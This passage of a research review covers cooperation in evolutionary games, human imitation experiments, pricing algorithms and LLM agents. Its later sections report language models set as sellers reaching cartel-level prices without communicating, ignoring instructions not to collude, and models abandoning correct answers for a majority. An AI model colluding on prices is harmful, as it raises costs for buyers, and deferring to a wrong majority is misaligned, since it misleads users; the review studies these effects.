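|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the row | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperator at the end of the row | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Defector next to her | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the end cooperator chooses between a cooperator who earned 4 and a defector who earned 3, so she is more likely to stay a cooperator. The defector next to her chooses between a cooperator who earned 1 and a defector who earned 0, so she is more likely to become a cooperator. The row of cooperators therefore tends to grow.

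Under imitation updating, players also count their own payoffs. The defector now weighs her own 3 and the other defector's 0 against the cooperator's 1. Because 1 is below the average of the three payoffs, she becomes a cooperator less than a third of the time. The end cooperator weighs her own 1 and her cooperating neighbor's 4 against the defector's 3. Because 3 is above the average, she becomes a defector slightly more than a third of the time. The row of cooperators therefore tends to shrink.

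Under a third rule, players with higher payoffs are more likely to pass their strategy to a random neighbour. Only the two players who meet at the boundary between cooperators and defectors then matter. The defector earns b and the cooperator b − 2c, so defection wins however large the benefit is.

The condition assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom and that the population is much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 players, it was necessary but not always sufficient, and it fitted less well when some players had many more neighbours than others. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* considers people who revise their strategies at different speeds, and reports that the threshold falls below the average number of neighbours if well-connected players revise less often than their neighbours.

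### Tit-for-tat and its mistakes

Cooperation can also spread without a grid or network if the same two people meet many times. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for a prisoner's dilemma of 200 rounds. Fourteen entered, and tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score, about 504 points per match. Two programs that cooperated in every round would have earned 600 each. After publishing the result, Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

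Tit-for-tat won the tournament even though it never outscored its opponent in a match. Because it opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move, it can only tie or finish slightly behind. But it earned 3 points per round with cooperative programs, while programs that exploited others did badly against each other.

Copying the successful can spread cooperation. Suppose that people in a fully mixed population play ten-round matches, and that each person either plays tit-for-tat or always defects.

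| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defecting** | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat earns one point less than a defector would against a defector, but 16 points more against another tit-for-tat player. It therefore earns more on average once more than one person in 17 plays it, and imitators then adopt it. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the general condition for a game in which cooperation costs c and benefits the other player by b: the chance of another meeting must exceed c/b. If helping costs 1 and is worth 3, that chance must be above one third. These results assume that people can copy the whole strategy, including replies they may never have seen.

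Mistakes are the main weakness of tit-for-tat. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when one defects by accident. The other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting, which gives each an average of 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting, for 1 point each. If each player errs independently in a small share of rounds, the pair spends a quarter of a long match cooperating, half taking turns defecting, and a quarter in mutual defection. Each then averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average in a long match, because the pair also waits longer for a mistake that restores cooperation.

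In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a more generous version of tit for tat that sometimes cooperates after a defection. A player who forgives one defection in three soon returns to cooperation after a mistake. With these payoffs, someone who always defects against her averages only about 2.3 per round, less than the 3 he could get by cooperating.

### Do people copy their best-paid neighbour?

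Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tested the grid models on 400 students in Germany. Groups of 16 played on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. They played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money, and after each round they saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same. In the other ten, the experimenters reshuffled everyone after each round, so no cluster of cooperators could last.

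Keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference to cooperation. About 70% of players cooperated at the start, and cooperation then declined in the same way with or without fixed neighbours. At first, 38% of choices did not match imitate-the-best, though this share shrank by about 4% per round. Players often changed their action for no visible reason. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Clusters of cooperators cannot form when so many people switch at random.

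Even the 62% overstates how much people copied. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and pointed out that the best-paid neighbour was nearly always a defector. Anyone who defected, for whatever reason, therefore appeared to be copying the best. When they assigned players to random neighbourhoods in the analysis, without changing anyone's choices, the choices matched the best-paid neighbour almost as often, though the small difference was statistically significant.

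The 2010 experiment by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues was closer to Nowak and May's original. It put 169 people on a 13-by-13 grid, with eight neighbours each and payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 euro cents. If the players had imitated the best, cooperation would have ended at zero or near 100%. Cooperation began above 50% and settled at around 20%, about the level in a control phase with changing neighbours. More than 70% of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's, but shuffled data gave a similar figure. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

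Many players instead followed a rule that Grujić and colleagues call "moody" conditional cooperation. They were more likely to cooperate when many of their neighbours had just cooperated, but only if they had just cooperated themselves. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated such players alongside steady cooperators and steady defectors, and its model predicts that the shape of the network makes no difference to cooperation.

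Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction with 1,229 people in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 people on a grid with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16, the kind of uneven network that imitation models had suggested should help cooperation most. On both networks, cooperation started at around 60% and fell to around 30%, and the two curves were nearly identical. Players could see their neighbours' payoffs, but a player's next choice was predicted by her neighbours' actions and her own last action, not by the largest payoff difference she saw.

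Network structure made little difference in a public goods game either. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), groups of 24 people played online on five different networks, from separate cliques to random links, and average contributions did not differ significantly. Players lowered their contributions after seeing neighbours give little as readily as they raised them after seeing neighbours give a lot, so the effects cancelled out.

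A more recent experiment did find an effect, but in a different game, the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports that an uneven network led to fairer offers when the experimenters gave its best-connected positions to people who cared strongly about fairness. These people influenced their neighbours by rejecting unfair offers, which does not require anyone to copy them.

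The evidence against copying the best is stronger for these games than for markets. In a market with many possible quantities, researchers can easily see a player move towards her most profitable rival's output. These games have only two actions, and one nearly always earns more, so researchers cannot easily tell a person who copies a successful defector from one who has worked out that defection earns more.

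### People who look at success and people who look at numbers

One way around this problem is to record what people choose to look at. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) first had 200 people play several games in groups of five, with 20 rounds per game. Before each decision, players could pay a small fee to see up to four facts about their group from the previous round. Some mostly asked what all four others had chosen, while others asked what two of them had chosen and how much those two had earned. Of the 145 people who asked for information in all three games that involved other players, 92 preferred the same kind throughout.

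A month later, the researchers sorted 160 of the participants into new groups according to what they had looked at. In a social dilemma, groups of people who looked at success cooperated significantly less and earned less than groups of people who looked at numbers. Initial selfishness doesn't explain the difference, because in the first round, before anyone had seen anything, 35% of the success-focused players and 36% of the others cooperated.

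The players' reactions explain the difference. Those who looked at earnings tended to switch when the opposite action had paid much more, which in a social dilemma usually meant switching to defection. Those who looked at how many others cooperated kept cooperating if many did. After defecting, they returned to cooperation 35% of the time, regardless of how many others had cooperated. A simulation with simplified versions of these reactions produced a similar gap. Because the researchers sorted people by what they preferred to see, the two kinds of group may have differed in other ways, although their equal start makes this less likely.

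Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West varied what players could see in public goods games they reported in 2017. Cooperation was lowest when players could observe how successful players behaved. Players preferred to copy successful group members, who contributed less, rather than the most common contribution.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

Cooperation also declines when people have nobody to copy. In most repeated public goods games, players see both what others contributed and what they earned themselves, so a fall in contributions could have several causes. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland that separated the two kinds of information. Contributions fell more when players saw their own payoffs, while seeing others' contributions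 had little or no effect.

Similarly, in the experiments in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learned to make the choice that earned them the most even when the rest of their group were computer players choosing at random. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports that Burton-Chellew and West's meta-analysis of 237 public goods games found that people defect sooner when it is easier to learn that defection pays. Looking at successful others may therefore speed up the spread of free riding, but free riding can spread without it.

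In these experiments, people learned mainly which choice paid best in a single round. Learning from one's own payoffs can lead to cooperation instead if the learner takes later rounds into account. In computer models of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a score for each action in each situation. After every round she updates the score of the action she took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the next situation).

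The number α sets how quickly a learner discards old experience, and γ sets how much the future counts. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning models with models of imitation and describes simulations of two learners in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator. The learners cooperated most when α was low and γ was high. They did so through win-stay, lose-shift, repeating actions that gave high payoffs and changing those that gave low ones.

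This strategy deters defection only if players give enough weight to future payoffs. Suppose both players use it and one defects, earning 1.2. Her partner then switches to defection while she continues to defect, so both earn 0 in the next round before returning to cooperation. Had she cooperated, she would have earned 1 in each of the two rounds. Defecting gains her 0.2 now and loses her 1 a round later, so it leaves her worse off if the next round's payoff counts for more than a fifth as much as today's. An imitate-if-better player never makes this comparison, because she looks only at who earned more in the last round.

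Reinforcement learning also supported cooperation in larger simulated groups. In public goods games on a grid, learners who could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common nearby began to cooperate at a lower multiplier than imitators did. In another study that Zheng and colleagues review, a network of neighbours helped cooperation among learners only if the agents they played with overlapped with the agents they learned from.

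Some researchers also think that these models describe people better. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways behaviour might change over time, including payoff-based copying, and only reinforcement learning produced stable moody conditional cooperation. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* gives another reason to doubt copying, which is that a strategy that works well for one player may work badly for another who has different partners. Players in its model therefore change strategy by considering their own payoffs instead of comparing themselves with someone else.

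Learners can also find new strategies that copiers then spread. Zheng and colleagues describe work by Su and others, who used reinforcement learning to discover a strategy that bases each move on the last two rounds. It did better than most known strategies in pairwise matches. In evolving populations, where successful strategies spread, it became dominant and raised cooperation.

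## Do pricing algorithms collude by copying one another?

When simulated learners are sellers, cooperation between them harms buyers by raising prices. Many shops now let software set their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. The review uses "algorithmic collusion" for cases in which learning programs reach prices above the Nash level although nobody programmed them to.

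Some pricing programs match a rival's price because their owners told them to, some copy whichever program in a group earns the most, and others learn by trial and error from their own profits. Discussions of the subject often confuse these three kinds of software. Matching is a form of imitation and can keep prices high, while copying the most profitable seller pushes prices down. Trial-and-error learning involves no imitation and can lead to competitive or high prices.

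### Software that matches a rival's price

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and 100 customers each buy from one of them or not at all. A seller that charges p has a pull of e^(8 − 4p) on customers, and buying nothing has a pull of 1. Each option's share of the customers is its pull divided by the sum of all three pulls.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
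|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash outcome | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Cartel outcome | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| B matches A | 1.66 | 1.66 | 29 | 29 |

If B never reacts, A gains about 7 per round by undercutting the cartel price. If B's software matches the cut one round later, A earns about 4.5 less per round than at the cartel price in every round after the first, so by the third round it has lost more than it gained. If the software matches the cut before any customer has bought, A loses from the start. B can deter A without making a threat or sending a message, because A only has to notice that B always follows.

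A program that matches price increases as well as cuts plays tit-for-tat, which lets A set the price for both sellers. If both charge 1.47 and A raises its price to 1.92, A earns only 12 in the first round, but both earn 34 from then on. So one matching seller is enough to produce the cartel outcome if the other looks ahead. A program that matches only cuts protects a high price but does not help sellers reach one, because a seller that raises its price alone keeps earning 12. People in the 1,200-round experiments learned to match prices without a program.

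Evidence from real markets fits this argument but seldom shows which rule the software follows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that Musolff (2022) documented repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with collusion, and that Brown and MacKay (2023) showed that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. The matching argument suggests that prices may rise because a slow seller gains little from a price cut if a faster rival can respond almost at once.

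In the best-known field study, of German fuel stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Bichler and colleagues put the rise at 28% and say prices did not change at stations without a local competitor. A margin is what a station keeps after paying for the fuel, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage. If a station kept 8 cents per litre, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents. Simple price matching does not fully explain the pattern, because one matching station should be enough to raise margins if its rival notices. Programs that learn to react to each other would explain the need for two adopters at least as well.

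### Programs that copy the most profitable firm

Copying the most profitable seller has the opposite effect to matching. In the market above, each seller's profit is (p − 1) × its pull × 100, divided by the total pull. The total is the same for both sellers, so the one with the higher (p − 1) × e^(8 − 4p) earns more, and this value peaks at a price of 1.25. Sellers that copy the best therefore follow every cut down to 1.25 and never follow an increase. Each then earns 12, compared with 22 in the Nash outcome.

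Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, used a simulated Cournot market to show how much depends on whose results a program learns from. Firms in the market chose quantities with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly replaces a population of candidate solutions with a new one. Candidates that did well are more likely to enter the new population, and the algorithm then recombines some of them and makes occasional random changes.

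*Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) describes two ways Vriend ran this algorithm. Under social learning, all firms shared one population of quantities, one per firm, so a profitable firm's quantity could spread to the others. Under individual learning, each firm had its own population and compared only its own results. The market reached the competitive outcome under social learning and the Nash outcome under individual learning.

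The reason is the same as in the two-firm market where buyers spend 120. A firm that expands from the Nash quantity lowers its rival's profit more than its own, so a shared population favours the larger quantity. A firm that learns alone notices only that its own profit has fallen, so it returns to the Nash quantity.

Other economists questioned the second half of Vriend's result. Jasmina Arifovic had found in 1994 that firms reached the competitive outcome under both kinds of learning. Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, traced the difference to how Vriend's firms evaluated their quantities and to the costs he assumed.

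Vallee and Yildizoglu explain the first of these points. Suppose a firm calculates what each quantity would have earned at last round's price instead of trying it. At the Nash outcome, where the price is 20, producing 4 seems to earn 10 + 4 × 10 = 50, but it actually earns 38.6 because the extra unit lowers the price. The firm keeps raising its output until the price equals the unit cost, so it reaches the competitive outcome without copying anyone. Vriend found that individual learning can lead to the Nash outcome if firms judge quantities by the profits they actually earned. Even then, according to *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (2009), the price and total output reach the Nash level but individual firms' quantities do not.

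Whether copying leads to collusion also depends on what the programs copy. Dixon, Wallis and Moss simulated two-firm Cournot markets in which each firm had a fixed rule for responding to the other's last output. The more successful rules spread through the population. Unless there was too much random noise, the firms moved towards a collusive or nearly collusive outcome. Unlike a single quantity, a rule can include a punishment for a rival that expands its output.

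### How Q-learning works

Most research on algorithmic collusion concerns programs that copy neither quantities nor rules. The usual example is Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that updates its scores with the reinforcement learning formula given earlier. The program keeps a table with one score for every price in every situation. A situation is usually the set of prices that the sellers charged in the last round.

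*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with seven possible prices, in which a seller looks only at its rival's last price, so the table has 49 scores. In most rounds the program charges the price with the highest score in the current situation. In the rest it charges a random price, because it learns nothing about prices it never tries. After each round it updates one score, using its profit and the highest score in the next situation.

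Suppose the only prices are 1.92 and 1.66, and the program gives next round's profit 90% of the weight of this round's. The long-run value of a price then depends on how the rival reacts:

| How the rival behaves | Value of keeping 1.92 | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges 1.92 | 403 | 410 |
| Charges 1.92 until undercut, then 1.66 for good | 337 | 304 |

The program does not calculate these values in advance, but its scores move towards them if the rival's behaviour is stable and the program tries both prices often enough. It can therefore learn, without a model of its rival, that a cut leads to a price war. Avoiding the cut is the better choice only if the program gives enough weight to the future. In this example, next round's profit must count for at least about 62% of this round's.

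Emilio Calvano and colleagues started much of the debate in 2020, when they let two Q-learning programs compete in a market with these costs and customers. Nisan and Zerah (2026) report in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that the programs typically gained about 70% of the difference between the Nash and cartel profits, which here means a profit of about 30 each. The programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

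The programs did not copy each other, though someone who saw only the prices could take this for tit-for-tat. Each program used its rival's price only to tell which situation it was in. The punishments also seem to depend on the partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose work Carissimo and colleagues summarise, found that high prices fell to competitive levels when programs met opponents they had not trained with. Software with a built-in matching rule would respond to a new rival in the same way as to the old one.

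### High prices that nobody tests

Sellers can also keep prices high without any punishment, because neither has found out that undercutting pays. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen to Q-learners. Suppose all scores start at zero and both sellers happen to charge 1.92 in every round while they experiment. The score for 1.92 rises above zero, while the scores for all other prices stay at zero because neither seller has tried them. When the experimenting ends, each seller picks the price with the highest score, so both charge 1.92 from then on. Either could earn 41 by switching to 1.66, but neither has learned this.

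Neither seller imitates the other here, and the argument does not favour high prices, since two sellers who happened to charge the competitive price throughout would lock in that price in the same way. Chica and colleagues calculate a minimum probability for such a lock-in, but the path to it becomes less likely the longer the sellers experiment, so the theorem shows that lock-in is possible, not that it is common. They also describe scores under which Q-learners do punish price cuts, for instance by never returning to the high price. If the sellers value future profits enough, such a strategy is an equilibrium, whereas charging a high price regardless of what the rival does generally is not.

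Researchers call collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the programs have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. More experimenting should end spurious collusion. Bichler and colleagues cite work in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude.

Competition between the people who set up the programs may have the same effect. In Carissimo and colleagues' simulations, two designers each choose how fast their program learns, how much it experiments and how much weight it gives to the future. Each designer wants the highest average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including those in which the program is still learning. Each had 1,000 settings to choose from. Each designer's choice was a best response to the other's in only one of the million possible pairs, and prices in that pair were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. To produce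 highly collusive prices, designers had to choose settings that were not in their individual interest. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that this kind of collusion needs coordination between designers. They tested only one simple market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, ask whether sellers that never look at their rivals' prices, and so cannot copy them, might still end up with high prices. Each seller in their model estimates how its sales depend on its own price, then charges the price that seems best, with a small random change to learn more.

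In one example, a seller with price p sells 2.5 − p + 0.4 × (rival's price) units, and production costs nothing. The Nash price is 1.56 and the cartel price is 2.08. Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by 1, its rival's price also rises by 1, so the seller loses only 0.6 units instead of 1. A seller that ignores its rival therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. It estimates its sales as 2.5 − 0.6p, and the best price for that estimate is 2.08, the cartel price. If the prices vary independently, the seller measures the true loss of 1 unit, and both sellers settle at 1.56.

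The outcome therefore depends on how much each seller varies its price independently. In three 10,000-round simulations of the same market, one pair of sellers ended near the Nash price, another near the cartel price and a third near neither. Wu and Zeevi prove that if all sellers ignore their rivals but keep experimenting enough, prices converge to the Nash price.

Ignoring rivals is also a poor way to collude on purpose. A seller that includes its rival's price in its estimates earns more than one that does not, whatever the other seller does. If all sellers choose this more profitable method, the market reaches the Nash outcome. The model assumes that sellers use rivals' prices only to estimate demand, not to punish price cuts.

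### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah identify a large class of pricing programs that do not collude. They call these programs "domination-avoiding" because they eventually almost stop using prices that have nearly always done worse than some other price. Suppose a rival charges either 1.92 or 1.66. Charging 1.66 rather than 1.92 earns 41 instead of 34 when the rival charges 1.92, and 29 instead of 20 when the rival charges 1.66. Because 1.92 has done worse in every past round, a domination-avoiding program eventually almost stops charging it.

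If both sellers use such programs, they first drop any price that earns less than some other price no matter what the rival charges. Some of the remaining prices then earn less than another against every price the rival still uses, so the sellers drop those too. Nisan and Zerah prove that this process continues down to the Nash price in two-seller markets like the one above. If the possible prices are at most 1 cent apart, both sellers end up charging within 2 cents of the Nash price in almost every round.

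This result still holds for programs that remember the last round's prices, provided they learn separately for each set of past prices. It does not apply to Q-learners, which also count the profits that follow from an action and so may keep a price that does worse in every single round. Nisan and Zerah show that two programs can collude even with a weaker safeguard, a guarantee that each will do almost as well on average as the best single price would have done in hindsight.

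Programs that copy the most profitable seller are outside the class for a different reason. They end up charging 1.25, although a price of 1.39 would have earned them 14 instead of 12 in every round. This breaks the rule, but buyers benefit from the lower price.

Programs that look ahead can collude without relying on luck. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study firms that form beliefs about their rivals' strategies, respond nearly optimally and drop beliefs that do not fit what they observe. Firms also sometimes try new beliefs at random, but less often when they expect high profits. The least satisfied firm is therefore the most likely to upset the current outcome, so the outcomes that last are those in which even that firm does well.

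Wang and Wu prove that in Cournot markets, if firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe each other accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more than the Nash profit. These firms don't copy one another. In Vega-Redondo's model, where firms do imitate, rare mistakes lead instead to the competitive outcome.

### Language models as sellers

Firms can also ask a language model to set prices. Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The models quickly reached high prices without communicating, and they often cited concern about price wars in their written plans. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how much they colluded.

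Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and to markets that mixed models from different companies. He used the cheapest versions of four models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. He told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In every round he gave it all four sellers' prices over the previous 20 rounds, but only its own sales and profits. He ran each kind of market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

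The Nash price in this market is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05. In the table, profit is scaled so that 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the cartel level. For buyers, 0 means they are as badly off as under a cartel, and 1 means they do as well as at the Nash outcome.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
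| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Sellers gained most when Gemini and Claude shared a market, but buyers then did about as badly as they would under a cartel. Buyers did best when a market had one model of each kind. In the markets with four GPT sellers, prices were so high that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both sellers and buyers.

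Copying the most profitable seller cannot explain these prices, because the models could not see one another's profits and such copying would have led to a price of 1.25, below every average in the table. GPT came closest to imitation. In each round it moved its price a little towards its rivals' prices, whatever they earned, which is matching in the sense used here. Matching makes prices alike but does not determine their level, and in 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers the price drifted to around 3.

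Gemini and Claude behaved more like the Q-learners that never test a lower price. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini cut its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. In four of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, the price stayed at the opening 3.00, which the models described as a stable cooperative equilibrium even though each firm earned less than half the Nash profit.

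Lower-priced sellers could keep an advantage because their high-priced rivals rarely retaliated. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. On the profit scale in the table, Gemini sellers earned 0.59 and DeepSeek sellers 0.87. DeepSeek earned only 0.24 when all the sellers were DeepSeek, so it gained a great deal from Gemini's high prices. In every two-model mixture without GPT, the model with the lower average price earned more.

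These rankings may not last, since stronger versions could behave differently. After Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, most of the differences between a mixed market and the average of the corresponding single-model markets could have been due to chance. He cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) with two-firm markets, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In that experiment, telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

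Language models can also collude by doing different things. In a study by Lin and colleagues (2024), two firms run by language models could each sell two goods. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, which divided the market between them.

### When does matching count as an agreement?

Competition law in most countries forbids competitors to agree on prices but allows a firm to take its rivals' prices into account. A shop that decides by itself to match its rival's price has therefore usually made no agreement, even if both shops' prices rise as a result. According to a 1988 US appeals court case quoted by Carissimo and colleagues, the law tolerates parallel pricing because courts could hardly devise an enforceable remedy, not because such pricing is desirable.

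Two shops that agree to use matching pricing software have formed a cartel. Bichler and colleagues describe a British investigation into online poster sellers that used simple pricing algorithms to carry out a cartel on Amazon. The same program can be lawful or unlawful, depending on what its owners agreed beforehand. This test is hard to apply to programs that learn to collude by themselves, because their owners may never have communicated or intended to collude.

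Carissimo and colleagues propose asking whether each firm chose its program's settings in its own interest or whether the settings make sense only as part of a joint plan. Lee points out that rules judging firms by their conduct face a difficulty, because the seller that raises the price may not be the one that profits most.

The economist Joseph Harrington has suggested a broader ban on programs that base their prices on rivals' past prices. It would cover matching software and Q-learners that react to a rival's last price. It would also cover programs that copy the most profitable seller, even though this copying lowers prices. It would not cover sellers that ignore their rivals, although their prices can also end up near the cartel level.

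## What happens when AI agents see and copy one another's successful behaviour?

In other experiments, AI agents can see how well their peers did, whereas the language models in Lee's markets could not see their rivals' profits. Agents that can see their peers' results often copy them, and sometimes they copy behaviour that brought no success.

### How language-model agents copy

An AI agent consists of a language model, written instructions and usually some tools, such as the ability to open files or run code. The model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so one agent can influence another only through the text that the other reads. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) contrasts this with older simulations, in which an agent copies the numbers that define a more successful agent's strategy. A language model instead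 reads about other agents' results, and its reaction depends on its training and on the wording of what it reads.

Experimenters have used several routes:

| Route | What the agent receives | Who decides what it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared record | Other agents' recent actions and results | The agent |
| Advice from survivors | The strategies and scores of the better-earning agents | The experimenters pick the advisers, and the agent adapts the advice |
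| Copied instructions | An altered version of a successful agent's instructions | The experimenters' procedure |

Agents may also share results without being told to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) found that agents with separate goals exchanged findings through shared files and performed better as a result.

Agents that copy their peers do not necessarily copy the successful ones. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) used LLM agents to repeat a search game that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had run with people. Sixteen players looked for the highest point on a hidden landscape over 15 rounds, and each saw where three neighbours had searched and what they had found. In 77% of rounds after the first, the agents chose a spot close to one that a neighbour had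 just tried, compared with 54% for people. But how much an agent copied was only weakly correlated with how much it earned (0.25, compared with 0.69 for people).

He and colleagues conclude that the agents largely copied positions regardless of their payoffs. The correlation may have been weak partly because almost every agent started at the exact centre of the map, so its neighbours' positions gave it no new information. When He and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to start at random, the agents copied even more (86%), the correlation rose to 0.42 and average payoffs rose by 9 points out of 100.

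Models also follow others when they cannot see any payoffs. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models switched from answers they had got right on their own to a majority's wrong answer. They were more likely to switch when the experimenters gave the majority credentials.

### Fewer discoveries

When people learn for themselves or copy others, copying can help the copier without helping the population. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) looked for the same problem in language models. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Before choosing, an agent could look up what one peer had just picked and earned. Thinking about this used part of a fixed allowance of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

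The agents copied good options. In 93% of comparable cases with GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found by itself. Yet these agents earned about 21% less over the 100 rounds than agents that could not look at each other, because the group settled on a few options early and stopped trying the rest. Two other models earned 1.5% and 4% more when they could look at peers, but used more tokens. A simple programmed rule for deciding when to look at a peer did benefit from looking, so the information was useful.

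Jha and colleagues let groups of five agents write, revise and copy instructions for solving tasks. At equal cost, groups that could copy were not clearly more accurate than agents working alone. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the five final sets of instructions descended on average from a single early revision when agents could copy, compared with almost five when they worked alone.

### Advice from the survivors

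In those experiments, one agent's choice did not reduce what another could earn. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, instead put agents in a social dilemma. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in pairs, never meeting the same partner twice. They took turns as donor and recipient. A donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount.

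Suppose a donor and a recipient each have 10 units, and the donor gives 5, which doubles on transfer. The donor now has 5 and the recipient has 20, so the pair gains 5 units but the donor falls 15 behind. If the donor gives nothing, the two stay level. An agent that copies the highest earners should therefore learn to be stingy, unless later donors give less to agents that were stingy before. Donors could do this because they saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back.

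After each game, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own versions, and joined the survivors for the next game. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations with each of three models, all now long out of date.

Cooperation grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it declined with GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the average share that donors gave rose by about 4.4% per generation for Claude and 1.2% for Gemini, and fell by 1.7% for GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs provide little evidence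 of what that level is.

Selecting survivors by payoff may not have caused the change in cooperation. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. If a model tends to make any advice it rewrites more generous, cooperation would grow even if the survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility but did not run the comparison that would test it.

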